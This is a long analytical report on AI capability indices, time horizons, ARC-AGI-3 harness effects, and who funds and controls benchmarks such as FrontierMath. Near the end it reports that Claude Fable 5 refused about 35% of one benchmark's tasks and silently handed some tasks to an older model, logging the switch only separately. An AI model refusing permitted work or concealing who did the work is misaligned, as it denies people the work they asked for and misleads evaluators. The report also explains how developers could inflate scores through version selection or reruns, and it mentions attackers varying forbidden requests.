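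The index used to give one best estimate for each model. Since November it has used a Bayesian method, which finds the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Epoch AI can therefore estimate the chance that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

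Estimates for the strongest models are the least certain, because those models get nearly everything right on most tests. In a toy calculation, *A benchmark is a sensor* places a model that scores 50% on the hardest FrontierMath problems at 161.6, give or take 0.75, and one that scores 95% at 176, give or take 4.

Epoch AI's statistical model can't handle a score of exactly 100%, so the software replaces it with 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a model has to be 33 points above the test's difficulty for an expected score of 99.9%, but only 22 points above it for 99%. A model's other scores limit the effect, but a model at the top of the index may have few scores far below 100%.

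### Rating what each question demands

The ECI shows how hard a benchmark is, but not why. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried to explain why individual questions are hard. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), uses 18 written rubrics. Most describe increasing levels of one demand, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Others cover how unusual a question is, how long it takes and how hard it is to guess the answer.

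A language model assigns each question a level on every rubric. A question about the chemical symbol for gold might get 1 for scientific knowledge and 0 for reasoning, while a logic puzzle might get 0 for scientific knowledge and 4 for reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls the full set of ratings a demand profile, which describes what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly.

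Testers can then draw a curve for each of a model's abilities. If a model answers 95% of questions correctly at reasoning level 1, 80% at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 20% at level 4, its reasoning ability is 3, the level at which it succeeds half the time. A question that needs difficult reasoning may also need obscure knowledge, so the curve for reasoning uses only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for reasoning.

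The ratings can also predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on questions from 63 tasks, then trained a separate program to predict success from the 18 ratings. Microsoft, whose researchers took part, reports an accuracy of about 88% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often the models answer correctly, because always predicting success would be 75% accurate for a model that gets 75% of questions right. Stronger evidence is that the program using the ratings predicted success better than programs that worked directly from the text of the questions, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

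The rubrics don't become easier as models improve, but testers can still run out of questions at the highest levels. The method also depends on the language model that assigns the ratings. If that model overrates or underrates how much reasoning a question needs, every ability estimate that uses the question will be slightly wrong.

### Timing people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that an AI system completes successfully 50% of the time. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

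METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 30 minutes and two hours give a length of one hour. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate, using the logarithm of task length as the measure of difficulty. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

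For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites horizons of about 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through these points predicts 91% success on ten-minute tasks, 26% on two-hour tasks and 5% on eight-hour tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler explanation, in which an agent has the same risk of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or about 18 minutes for this model, close to the measured 20.

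METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. That model was still the latest addition in August.

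METR had already enlarged its task set in January. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger set was also nearly saturated. METR can still say that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and the new tasks barely changed that figure. But METR can't measure the strongest models precisely.

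METR also warns against reading a horizon too literally:

- A two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks lasting from 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.
- The timed professionals were new to each project. An employee who already knows the code would often be faster, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new freelancer's work.
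- The tasks are self-contained and software can check the answers. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their success rates drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole.
- Horizons in other fields have also grown exponentially, but from different starting points. METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time it takes humans. Using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, they replaced METR's straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier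 than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

### What each scale assumes

| | Epoch Capabilities Index | ADeLe | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of difficulty | Which models do well on which benchmarks | Rubrics that a language model applies | How long people take |
| Main assumption | One number describes a model | The rated demands are what makes questions hard | Tasks that take people longer are harder for AI |
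| Result | A position relative to other models | A level for each ability | A length of human working time |

The time horizon is the easiest of these to explain to a manager, but it is expensive to measure because somebody has to time people on every new task. *BRIDGE* (2026) describes a cheaper method that estimates difficulty from AI systems' results and converts it into human time, using tasks for which both are known. The accuracy of the conversion depends on how consistently estimated difficulty tracks human time, and Nguyen and Fithian found that relationship to be uneven.

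The ECI and the time horizon broadly agree. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with known time horizons to fit a formula that converts ECI scores into time horizons. On the remaining models, the formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. When the ECI launched, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon.

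### One dimension or several

An index that gives each model one number loses little information about the uneven abilities that the AGI Score was designed to reveal if models that are better at one thing are nearly always better at everything else. Zhu found one dominant factor in benchmark scores, which supports this view. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from a different set of benchmarks. But release dates may account for some of this correlation and some of Zhu's factor.

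Ho and colleagues' one-number model, which underlies the ECI, explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. Some of the remaining variation follows model families. Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In an analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second component, "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

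This second component is small, but it can reverse a ranking. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which are more useful to someone choosing a model for work in one of those fields.

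The objection is much stronger when people are placed on the same scale as models. Most people solve nearly all of ARC-AGI's original puzzles but score barely better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on the puzzles. No single order of difficulty can fit both groups, so a point on the ECI can't represent "human level".

*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, estimates four abilities for each model and group of people instead of one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicted test scores left out of the analysis far better than a one-ability version did. Because the data included people, this improvement doesn't show how much using four abilities would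 help when comparing only models.

The data are also too sparse to show what the extra dimensions are. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different sets of abilities until the researchers added two assumptions. They required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that new releases in a model family usually improve on earlier ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In late August 2026, before GPT-6 came out, six runs put the best models above average people in fluid intelligence and four put them below.

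## Deciding what software and memory the system may use

Leaderboards and indices attach a score to a model's name. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had two scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, 13.3% and 38.3%. Both scores came from the same games and the same scoring rule, which compares the model's number of actions with people's. Only the harness differed, mainly in what it let the model remember.

### What the standard harness left out

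A model playing ARC-AGI-3 gets a new request before every action, and its only record of the game is what the harness includes in that request. ARC Prize's standard harness included past moves and the brief notes the model wrote with them. It left out the private reasoning the model produced before each visible answer. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

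A screen in these games has 64 by 64 cells and takes up at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 screens fit within this limit. A player who needed 60 actions to finish a level would lose access to the first moves well before the end.

OpenAI looked into Sol's attempts because the model had done well at other games, including *Pokémon FireRed*, but seemed slow and confused in these. Sol lost its reasoning after every action, so it had to work out each game again from scratch. It might see that it had moved left three times, but not that it had done so to test whether a wall was solid.

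OpenAI then switched on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. The first keeps the private reasoning in the record. The second, called compaction, summarises a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, Sol almost tripled its score and wrote about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

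The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports François Chollet's reply. He said that software built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remains off limits, while general settings that any customer can switch on are acceptable. He granted that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies offer different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

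However, the article's headline comparison is not valid, because Claude Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private games and Sol's 38.3% came from the public ones. The two sets are not interchangeable, since Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private games with the same standard harness.

### Astra's twelve runs

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses, running each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the model company's own features for managing memory. For Astra, these were retained reasoning and compaction.

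| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

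With the adapter, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with maximum effort on the standard harness. It also cost less at every effort level. In games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process) and were 3.66 times as fast.

In the standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off thinks in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. At low effort, it would do some of that thinking in private and then lose it. But ARC Prize ran each combination only once, so the lower score at low effort could also be partly luck. The twelve runs cost about $360,000 at list prices, so repeating them would be expensive.

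Press reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. With the standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

TNW's title goes too far in the other direction. Retained reasoning and compaction brought a much stronger model close to 100%, but Sol, which OpenAI had given the same two memory features in July, got only 38.3% on the public games.

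### The ranking changes with the harness

Models from three companies now score above 97% with their providers' features. Faisal gives the standard score of one model from each company. Claude Fable 5.2's higher figure comes from ARC Prize's results table. The table doesn't list the harness, but the figure presumably comes from the adapter, because it is well above the model's standard score.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
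|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest with the adapter, but Fable 5.2 scores highest without it. The adapter scores are now too close together to separate the models much, while the standard scores are spread over 31 points. ARC-AGI-3 can therefore still rank the best models only with the standard harness, and that ranking partly reflects how well each model performs after losing its reasoning.

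### One interface for everyone

ARC Prize defends its standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every model, as a way to compare models from different companies. If each model runs with its own company's software, a small lead may come from a better summariser rather than a better model.

It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The harness supplies everything needed to solve each game, and the model decides what to save in its notes. A capable person who knew that they would forget everything except their notes would learn to write good ones. Astra wrote good notes fairly often. One of them, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and which way it faced. A harness that stores everything for the model does not test the ability to decide what to write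 down.

Another advantage of the notes is that outsiders can read them. The adapter, by contrast, preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so nobody outside OpenAI can check what information Astra kept from one move to the next.

OpenAI argues that a test should match the way a model is trained and used. It trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, and its products keep those messages. Sol scored 13.3% when the messages were discarded, which doesn't happen in ChatGPT or Codex, so that score is a poor guide to what Sol can do in those products.

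The same interface can also handicap some models more than others. A model whose training encouraged it to keep its plans in private reasoning loses more than one that writes its plans in the visible reply. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. Models differ widely in how much they gain from the adapter, which could be because the standard harness suits some models better, but could also be because some are weaker at taking notes.

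The way people were tested supports OpenAI's side. ARC Prize's testing policy aims at the same procedure for people and machines, but the standard harness erases the model's reasoning after each move. Human testers had no written record of earlier screens, which the model did have, but they could remember why they had tried something. The adapter lets the model keep its reasoning as well, so it is the fairer basis for comparing a model's efficiency with people's. The standard harness is better for finding out which models can organise their own memory without help from the software.

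ARC Prize decided to publish both results on its leaderboard, each labeled with its harness. Its separate results table still gives one unlabeled figure per model, so a reader who looks only there will see GPT-6.2's 100% but not its 70.3%.

### Testing a model or a whole system

The same choice arises in every test of a modern AI product, which usually combines a model with instructions, tools and sometimes other models. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole combination because developers keep its workings private, the parts may not be separable, and testing the model alone would reveal little about the product people use. They add that the human brain also has specialised, connected parts, and nobody insists on testing one of them alone.

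Burnell and colleagues admit that this approach can spoil a test. If a system searches the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the result measures its searching instead of its memory. Their protocol requires giving people the same search engine, which makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory. They have no general rule for this and leave the choice of tools to be made for each test.

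ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to predict the guards' patrols and a fourth to check those predictions against what happened. Astra deserves credit for these programs because nobody supplied them. But the human testers could not run code and had no notepad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of Astra and its tools.

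Dividing an AI into model and system doesn't distinguish software that would help with almost any task from software for one kind of task. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) separates the two and measures how much small changes to each can matter. Its general agent could use files and run code, and it worked unchanged on ARC-AGI-3, a set of mazes and practical computer tasks. Rodionov then changed one instruction, telling the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A short script would reply with a reminder of the goal and let the agent continue.

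This raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by between 1.4 and 7.3 points, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Scores also rose in seven of eight maze comparisons but changed little on the computer tasks. The improved agent used more tokens, so it may have done better simply because it worked for longer.

An agent built for ARC-AGI-3 still beat the general one, although its software contained no extra rules or solutions. Part of the gap came from the need to press reset after failing a game, which the general agent's instructions already explained. Letting a script press reset closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap. Such a script might count as made for the benchmark under Chollet's rule, but it adds no knowledge of how any game works. Readers can therefore ignore a lead of a few points when two models ran in different harnesses.

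Software built for the games can have a far larger effect. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reports 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Schema, a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program. Sol's public score ranges from 13% to 95%, depending on the harness.

The highest figure is partly due to how runs were counted. Zeng and colleagues first ran Sol at its second-highest effort, then reran every game that scored below 80 at maximum effort and kept the better result. Suppose a system scores 100 on half its attempts at any game and 0 on the rest. Its average is 50, but rerunning the failures and keeping the better score would raise the average to 75 without making the system any more capable. Schema's gain is much too large to come from this alone, but the highest figure isn't directly comparable with a single-run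 score.

### Substitutes for missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues would object to some of these systems even if everyone used identical software. They warn of "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strong ability to make up for a missing one. Their main example is pasting a project's whole history into a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. They argue that this uses working memory in place of long-term storage, and that it is expensive, inefficient and unworkable on long projects.

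Their other example is internet search. A system that often invents facts can look them up, which hides its unreliable recall. Searching can also hide that the system has no memory of its own experience, though a search engine can't find what a user told the system last week. A database of private documents helps with this, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider looking up records a poor replacement for a memory that learns from events and connects them. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

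Burnell and colleagues, who judge a system only by what it achieves, disagree with the premise. They would measure memory by how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately. A system that meets a human standard on all three has a good memory, whether it stores the information in weights, in files or in summaries.

Calling a substitute for memory a contortion is useful as a prediction that the substitute will fail under a heavier load, which a tester can check. If the substitute worked in every situation where memory works, the term would only be a complaint about engineering. For example, an assistant that reads and writes 200,000 tokens a day would fill a context window of one million tokens in five days. To cover a year of 250 working days, it would have to compress 50 million tokens to one million, discarding 98% of the text without knowing what anyone will later ask about.

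ARC-AGI-3 makes no such demand on a system. Its human testers had at most 30 minutes for each game, and nearly everything worth remembering concerns the rules and the current position. Compaction works well there because it is fairly clear what a summary should include. Astra's score of 99.9% is therefore little reason to expect it to remember an arbitrary word list after two days of other work.

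A better check would repeat the memory tasks after the system has taken in a day, a week and several months of material, and would include questions about details that seemed unimportant at the time. The hypothetical Factotum, which relies on notes its harness pastes in, might pass after a day and fail after a month. If it passed every time at a tolerable cost, there would be little reason to deny that it could remember.

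Under the framework in *A Definition of AGI*, a grader might still have to fail a system that remembers by using its company's built-in notes. The memory tasks require a new session with external tools disabled, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify whether built-in notes count as an external tool. One grader could switch the notes off and award none of the ten points for storage, while another could leave them on and award all ten, so graders should publish which setting they used.

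### The settings to report

A score is hard to interpret, and impossible to reproduce, without the following details:

- **The model and its reasoning effort.** The report should also mention if customers can't buy that setting. TNW reports that OpenAI changed Sol's published score on another benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%, using an effort level that Sol does not offer commercially.
- **The set of questions.** Public and private questions may differ in difficulty as well as in secrecy.
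- **The harness.** Readers need to know who wrote it, whether it was meant for this benchmark, and where to find the code. ARC Prize publishes its code and a replay of each game.
- **The instructions and inputs.** These include the prompt, the format of any images, the actions available and whether the model knows how it will be scored.
- **Memory.** The report should state whether private reasoning carries over, how much text fits, what happens when the space runs out, and whether anything survives into a new session.
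- **Tools.** ARC Prize turns off code execution and web search by default, the latter because a search could leak private games, and promises to declare any exception.
- **Limits.** A cap on time, actions or spending can end a run that would have succeeded.
- **Runs.** Testers should give the number of attempts, the rule for choosing among them and the treatment of crashes. OpenAI has put the usual noise in evaluations at a few percentage points, according to TNW.
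- **Cost.** The figure should say whose prices it uses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* has a note that it shows only systems costing under $10,000, and the testing policy caps runs at the same amount, but all twelve Astra runs cost more.
- **The human conditions.** People's tools, time and access to notes belong next to the machine's.

GPT-6 Astra, at high reasoning effort, scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in one run that cost $18,817 at list prices. It had no code execution or web search. It used ARC Prize's Provider Adapter, which kept the model's private reasoning and summarised long histories.

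## Who pays for, holds and checks the test

A company could publish all of these details and still mislead readers if it had trained its model on the answers or hidden the runs that went badly. Outsiders can rule this out only if they know who paid for the questions, who holds them, who runs the models and who decides what to publish. Ideally, a company whose models are being tested would do none of these things, but in practice testers need the companies' models and often their money.

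### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer, so a computer can mark it. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level.

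Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, up from 2% for earlier models. Around that time, Epoch AI disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work, but it explained the terms only later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems and owned them. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

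The contract also barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and got it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. But the contract didn't stop Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and many of them didn't know. Their confidentiality agreements covered only the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. They therefore had no chance to refuse to help OpenAI or to ask for more money. Epoch AI has promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they start.

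In a comment on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI also denied using them to guide o3's development. Outsiders can't check either statement, and a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between versions of a model. If 20 equally good versions could each solve a quarter of 250 problems on average, the highest score would typically be about 30% by chance.

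Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the 50 held-out problems, The Decoder reported.

### What 50 held-out problems can detect

OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions for the 50 held-out problems, so Epoch AI can compare a model's score on these with its score on the other 250. If the model had memorised the 250 solutions, the gap would be very large. A small advantage is much harder to detect, because a model that solves about a quarter of the problems could easily show a gap of up to 13 points by luck. The comparison would therefore not reveal the five points gained by choosing the luckiest of 20 versions.

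Having the questions is also an advantage. A company could pay mathematicians to solve them, or write similar problems and train on those.

### Errors in problems that few people can see

Only 12 of FrontierMath's problems are public. Keeping the rest private protects them from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from auditing them the way FutureHouse audited Humanity's Last Exam. Early human reviews suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to the marketing firm Digital Applied (2026). In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

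Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark on 12 June after checking by hand. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The corrections raised all the models' scores but left their ranking broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. For 19 months, then, FrontierMath had been a better guide to which model was ahead than to how much mathematics any of them could do. Because OpenAI had most of the solutions, it could have looked for the errors throughout that time, unlike its competitors.

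The old errors in the answer key could still help detect leaks. A model that solves a problem correctly won't give the key's wrong answer, so a model that does give it may have seen the key, although some mistakes are easy for a model and a mathematician to make independently. One match would therefore be weak evidence, but a dozen would strongly suggest a leak.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

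When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Two of the tier's 43 problems are public, so 97.6% means Astra solved 40 of the 41 private ones.

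The corrections explain very little of this rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% on the original 50 would have scored only 8% on the other 31.

OpenAI's access can't explain the whole score either. Epoch AI says that access covers a subset of FrontierMath. If OpenAI lacked the solutions to, say, ten of the 41 problems, Astra must have solved at least nine of those ten. Access was a much more serious concern when o3 scored 25%, because a model could have reached that score by solving only problems whose solutions its developer had.

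Epoch AI has since turned to problems that nobody has solved, so no sponsor can have the answers. It launched one such set in July, and its *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes the procedure. Each model gets four attempts at a problem and may search the web. A program checks the solution, and a mathematician has to confirm it before it counts towards the headline total. In September, Epoch AI's *AI in math* announced another set, of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Solving such a problem is very strong evidence of ability, but a failure is hard to interpret, because the problem may be beyond any person or machine for decades and there is no human score for comparison.

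### Why ARC Prize would not test Claude Fable 5

ARC Prize also takes money from AI companies, but on different terms. Under its testing policy, sponsors get no access to unpublished tasks and no say over what ARC Prize tests or when it publishes results. ARC Prize names all its donors, and staff with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about that company's models. It must publish results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the end of testing if the model is already public. A panel of three academics, including Melanie Mitchell, reviews the policy but not the individual results.

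The semi-private tasks are most likely to leak during testing, because ARC Prize has to send them to the servers of the company whose model is being tested. It therefore requires every company to agree to keep no copy of the tasks or the model's answers (zero data retention).

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and that day began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of customers who previously had zero retention. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under this rule and said it would post results if it could test without handing over the questions.

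Anthropic's reason was that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Each variation may look harmless by itself. By default, no employee could read the stored text, and a log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless its safety systems had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

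ARC Prize had to consider that deleting the tasks wouldn't help once a company had trained on them. It would then have to design new games and pay people to test them. An exception for Anthropic would also have been unfair to companies that had accepted the rule. ARC Prize can't verify zero retention from outside, but the agreement makes keeping a copy a breach of contract. This is better protection than a rule that allows copies but restricts who can read them.

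ARC Prize also looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. On ARC-AGI-1, where the public puzzles are easier, a shrinking gap could mean the semi-private ones have leaked. This check no longer works for the best models, because the gap also disappears when a model gets nearly everything right, and several now score 98.5%.

Businesses also objected to the retention rule, and Microsoft restricted its own use of the models. In September, Anthropic announced that eligible customers could use the new Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that a later system would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, other customers still need the company's express authorisation for zero retention.

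ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic presumably gave ARC Prize an exemption, though neither organisation seems to have announced one. Fable 5.2, released in November, is the first Fable model with a score on ARC-AGI-3; Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 have none. ARC Prize protected its tasks, but the public had to wait for an independent score on one of the strongest models of the summer.

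Companies can also limit outside tests without keeping any data. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It sometimes handed a task to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through and recorded the switch only in a separate log. An evaluator who didn't check the log would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 on Claude Opus 5 at only one level of reasoning effort because of a "short testing window", according to its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Governments can also interrupt testing. Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic's announcement that an order had forced the company to disable Fable 5 for all customers.

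### What 33 signatures show

*A Definition of AGI* avoids one of these problems, because none of its authors lists OpenAI, Google or Anthropic as an affiliation. Its long author list doesn't show that experts agree on the definition, because people who disagreed would not have signed it, and readers don't know how many declined. Hendrycks and colleagues describe no vote among themselves and record no dissent.

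The 33 authors agreed to publish a definition based on a well-educated adult, a list of ten equally weighted abilities, and scores for two models. Each of them may not have chosen the same list or weights alone. Olawale Salaudeen, for example, also co-wrote the paper by Sühr and colleagues against giving human tests to AI. Having many authors doesn't guarantee careful checking either, since GPT-5's total in the first version didn't match its detailed scores.

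Few of the paper's authors come from psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Six, including Hendrycks, belong to the Center for AI Safety, and most of the others are computer scientists. Only Kevin McGrew works at an institute for psychological testing. He is very well qualified to apply CHC theory correctly, but he helped build it, so he is not an independent judge of whether it was the right theory to use. The paper cites critics of the theory, but none of them is an author.

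To measure consensus, someone could ask a broad sample of psychologists and AI researchers to choose abilities and weights independently, then publish the range of answers. Suppose their weights for memory storage ran from 2% to 25%, with the other nine abilities sharing the rest equally. GPT-5's total would then range from 62% at the lowest weight to about 48% at the highest. Readers would learn more about expert opinion from a wide range than from a single total published under 33 names.

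The list has some value because if a sceptic such as Gary Marcus accepts the same target as more optimistic co-authors, neither side can easily change it once a model gets close.

### A laboratory that writes its own framework

All 13 people who wrote DeepMind's framework did the work at Google DeepMind, and the framework may one day rank the company's Gemini models. Aguilera Briones compares such cases to a safety standard written by the company it regulates. The standard may be technically correct, but the company's interest makes it less suitable as a public rule.

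Readers can check the framework for choices that help its authors' employer. Testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, suits companies that sell finished products. Treating speed separately from the ten faculties suits systems that think for a long time. Burnell and colleagues give reasonable arguments for both choices, and neither obviously favours Google over OpenAI. The choice of tasks for each faculty leaves more room for bias, because a company could, without bad intent, prefer tasks that resemble its researchers' existing work.

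Burnell and colleagues call for an independent audit of both the tasks and the results, which is a stronger commitment than most benchmarks make. But they don't name an auditor or say who would pay, who would hold the tasks, or whether the auditor could publish without Google's consent. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI shows why these details matter, because it allowed Epoch AI to publish test results but not to say who had paid for the test.

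### Ways to keep the test independent

| Arrangement | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators, such as METR and Epoch AI | Developers who choose flattering settings or hide bad results | They need access to the models, and sometimes money, from the developers |
| Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Dependence on the companies' money | Their priorities can change with the government, and some results stay secret |
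| Competitions with code run offline | Leaks through a company's servers | The largest commercial models can't take part |
| Records held by the tester | Copies of the questions on a company's servers | The tester must still trust the company's software |

Government institutes have tested models before release, but under voluntary agreements and mainly for dangerous capabilities. A government that wanted to verify a claim of AGI would need to fund tests of memory, learning and social skills as well.

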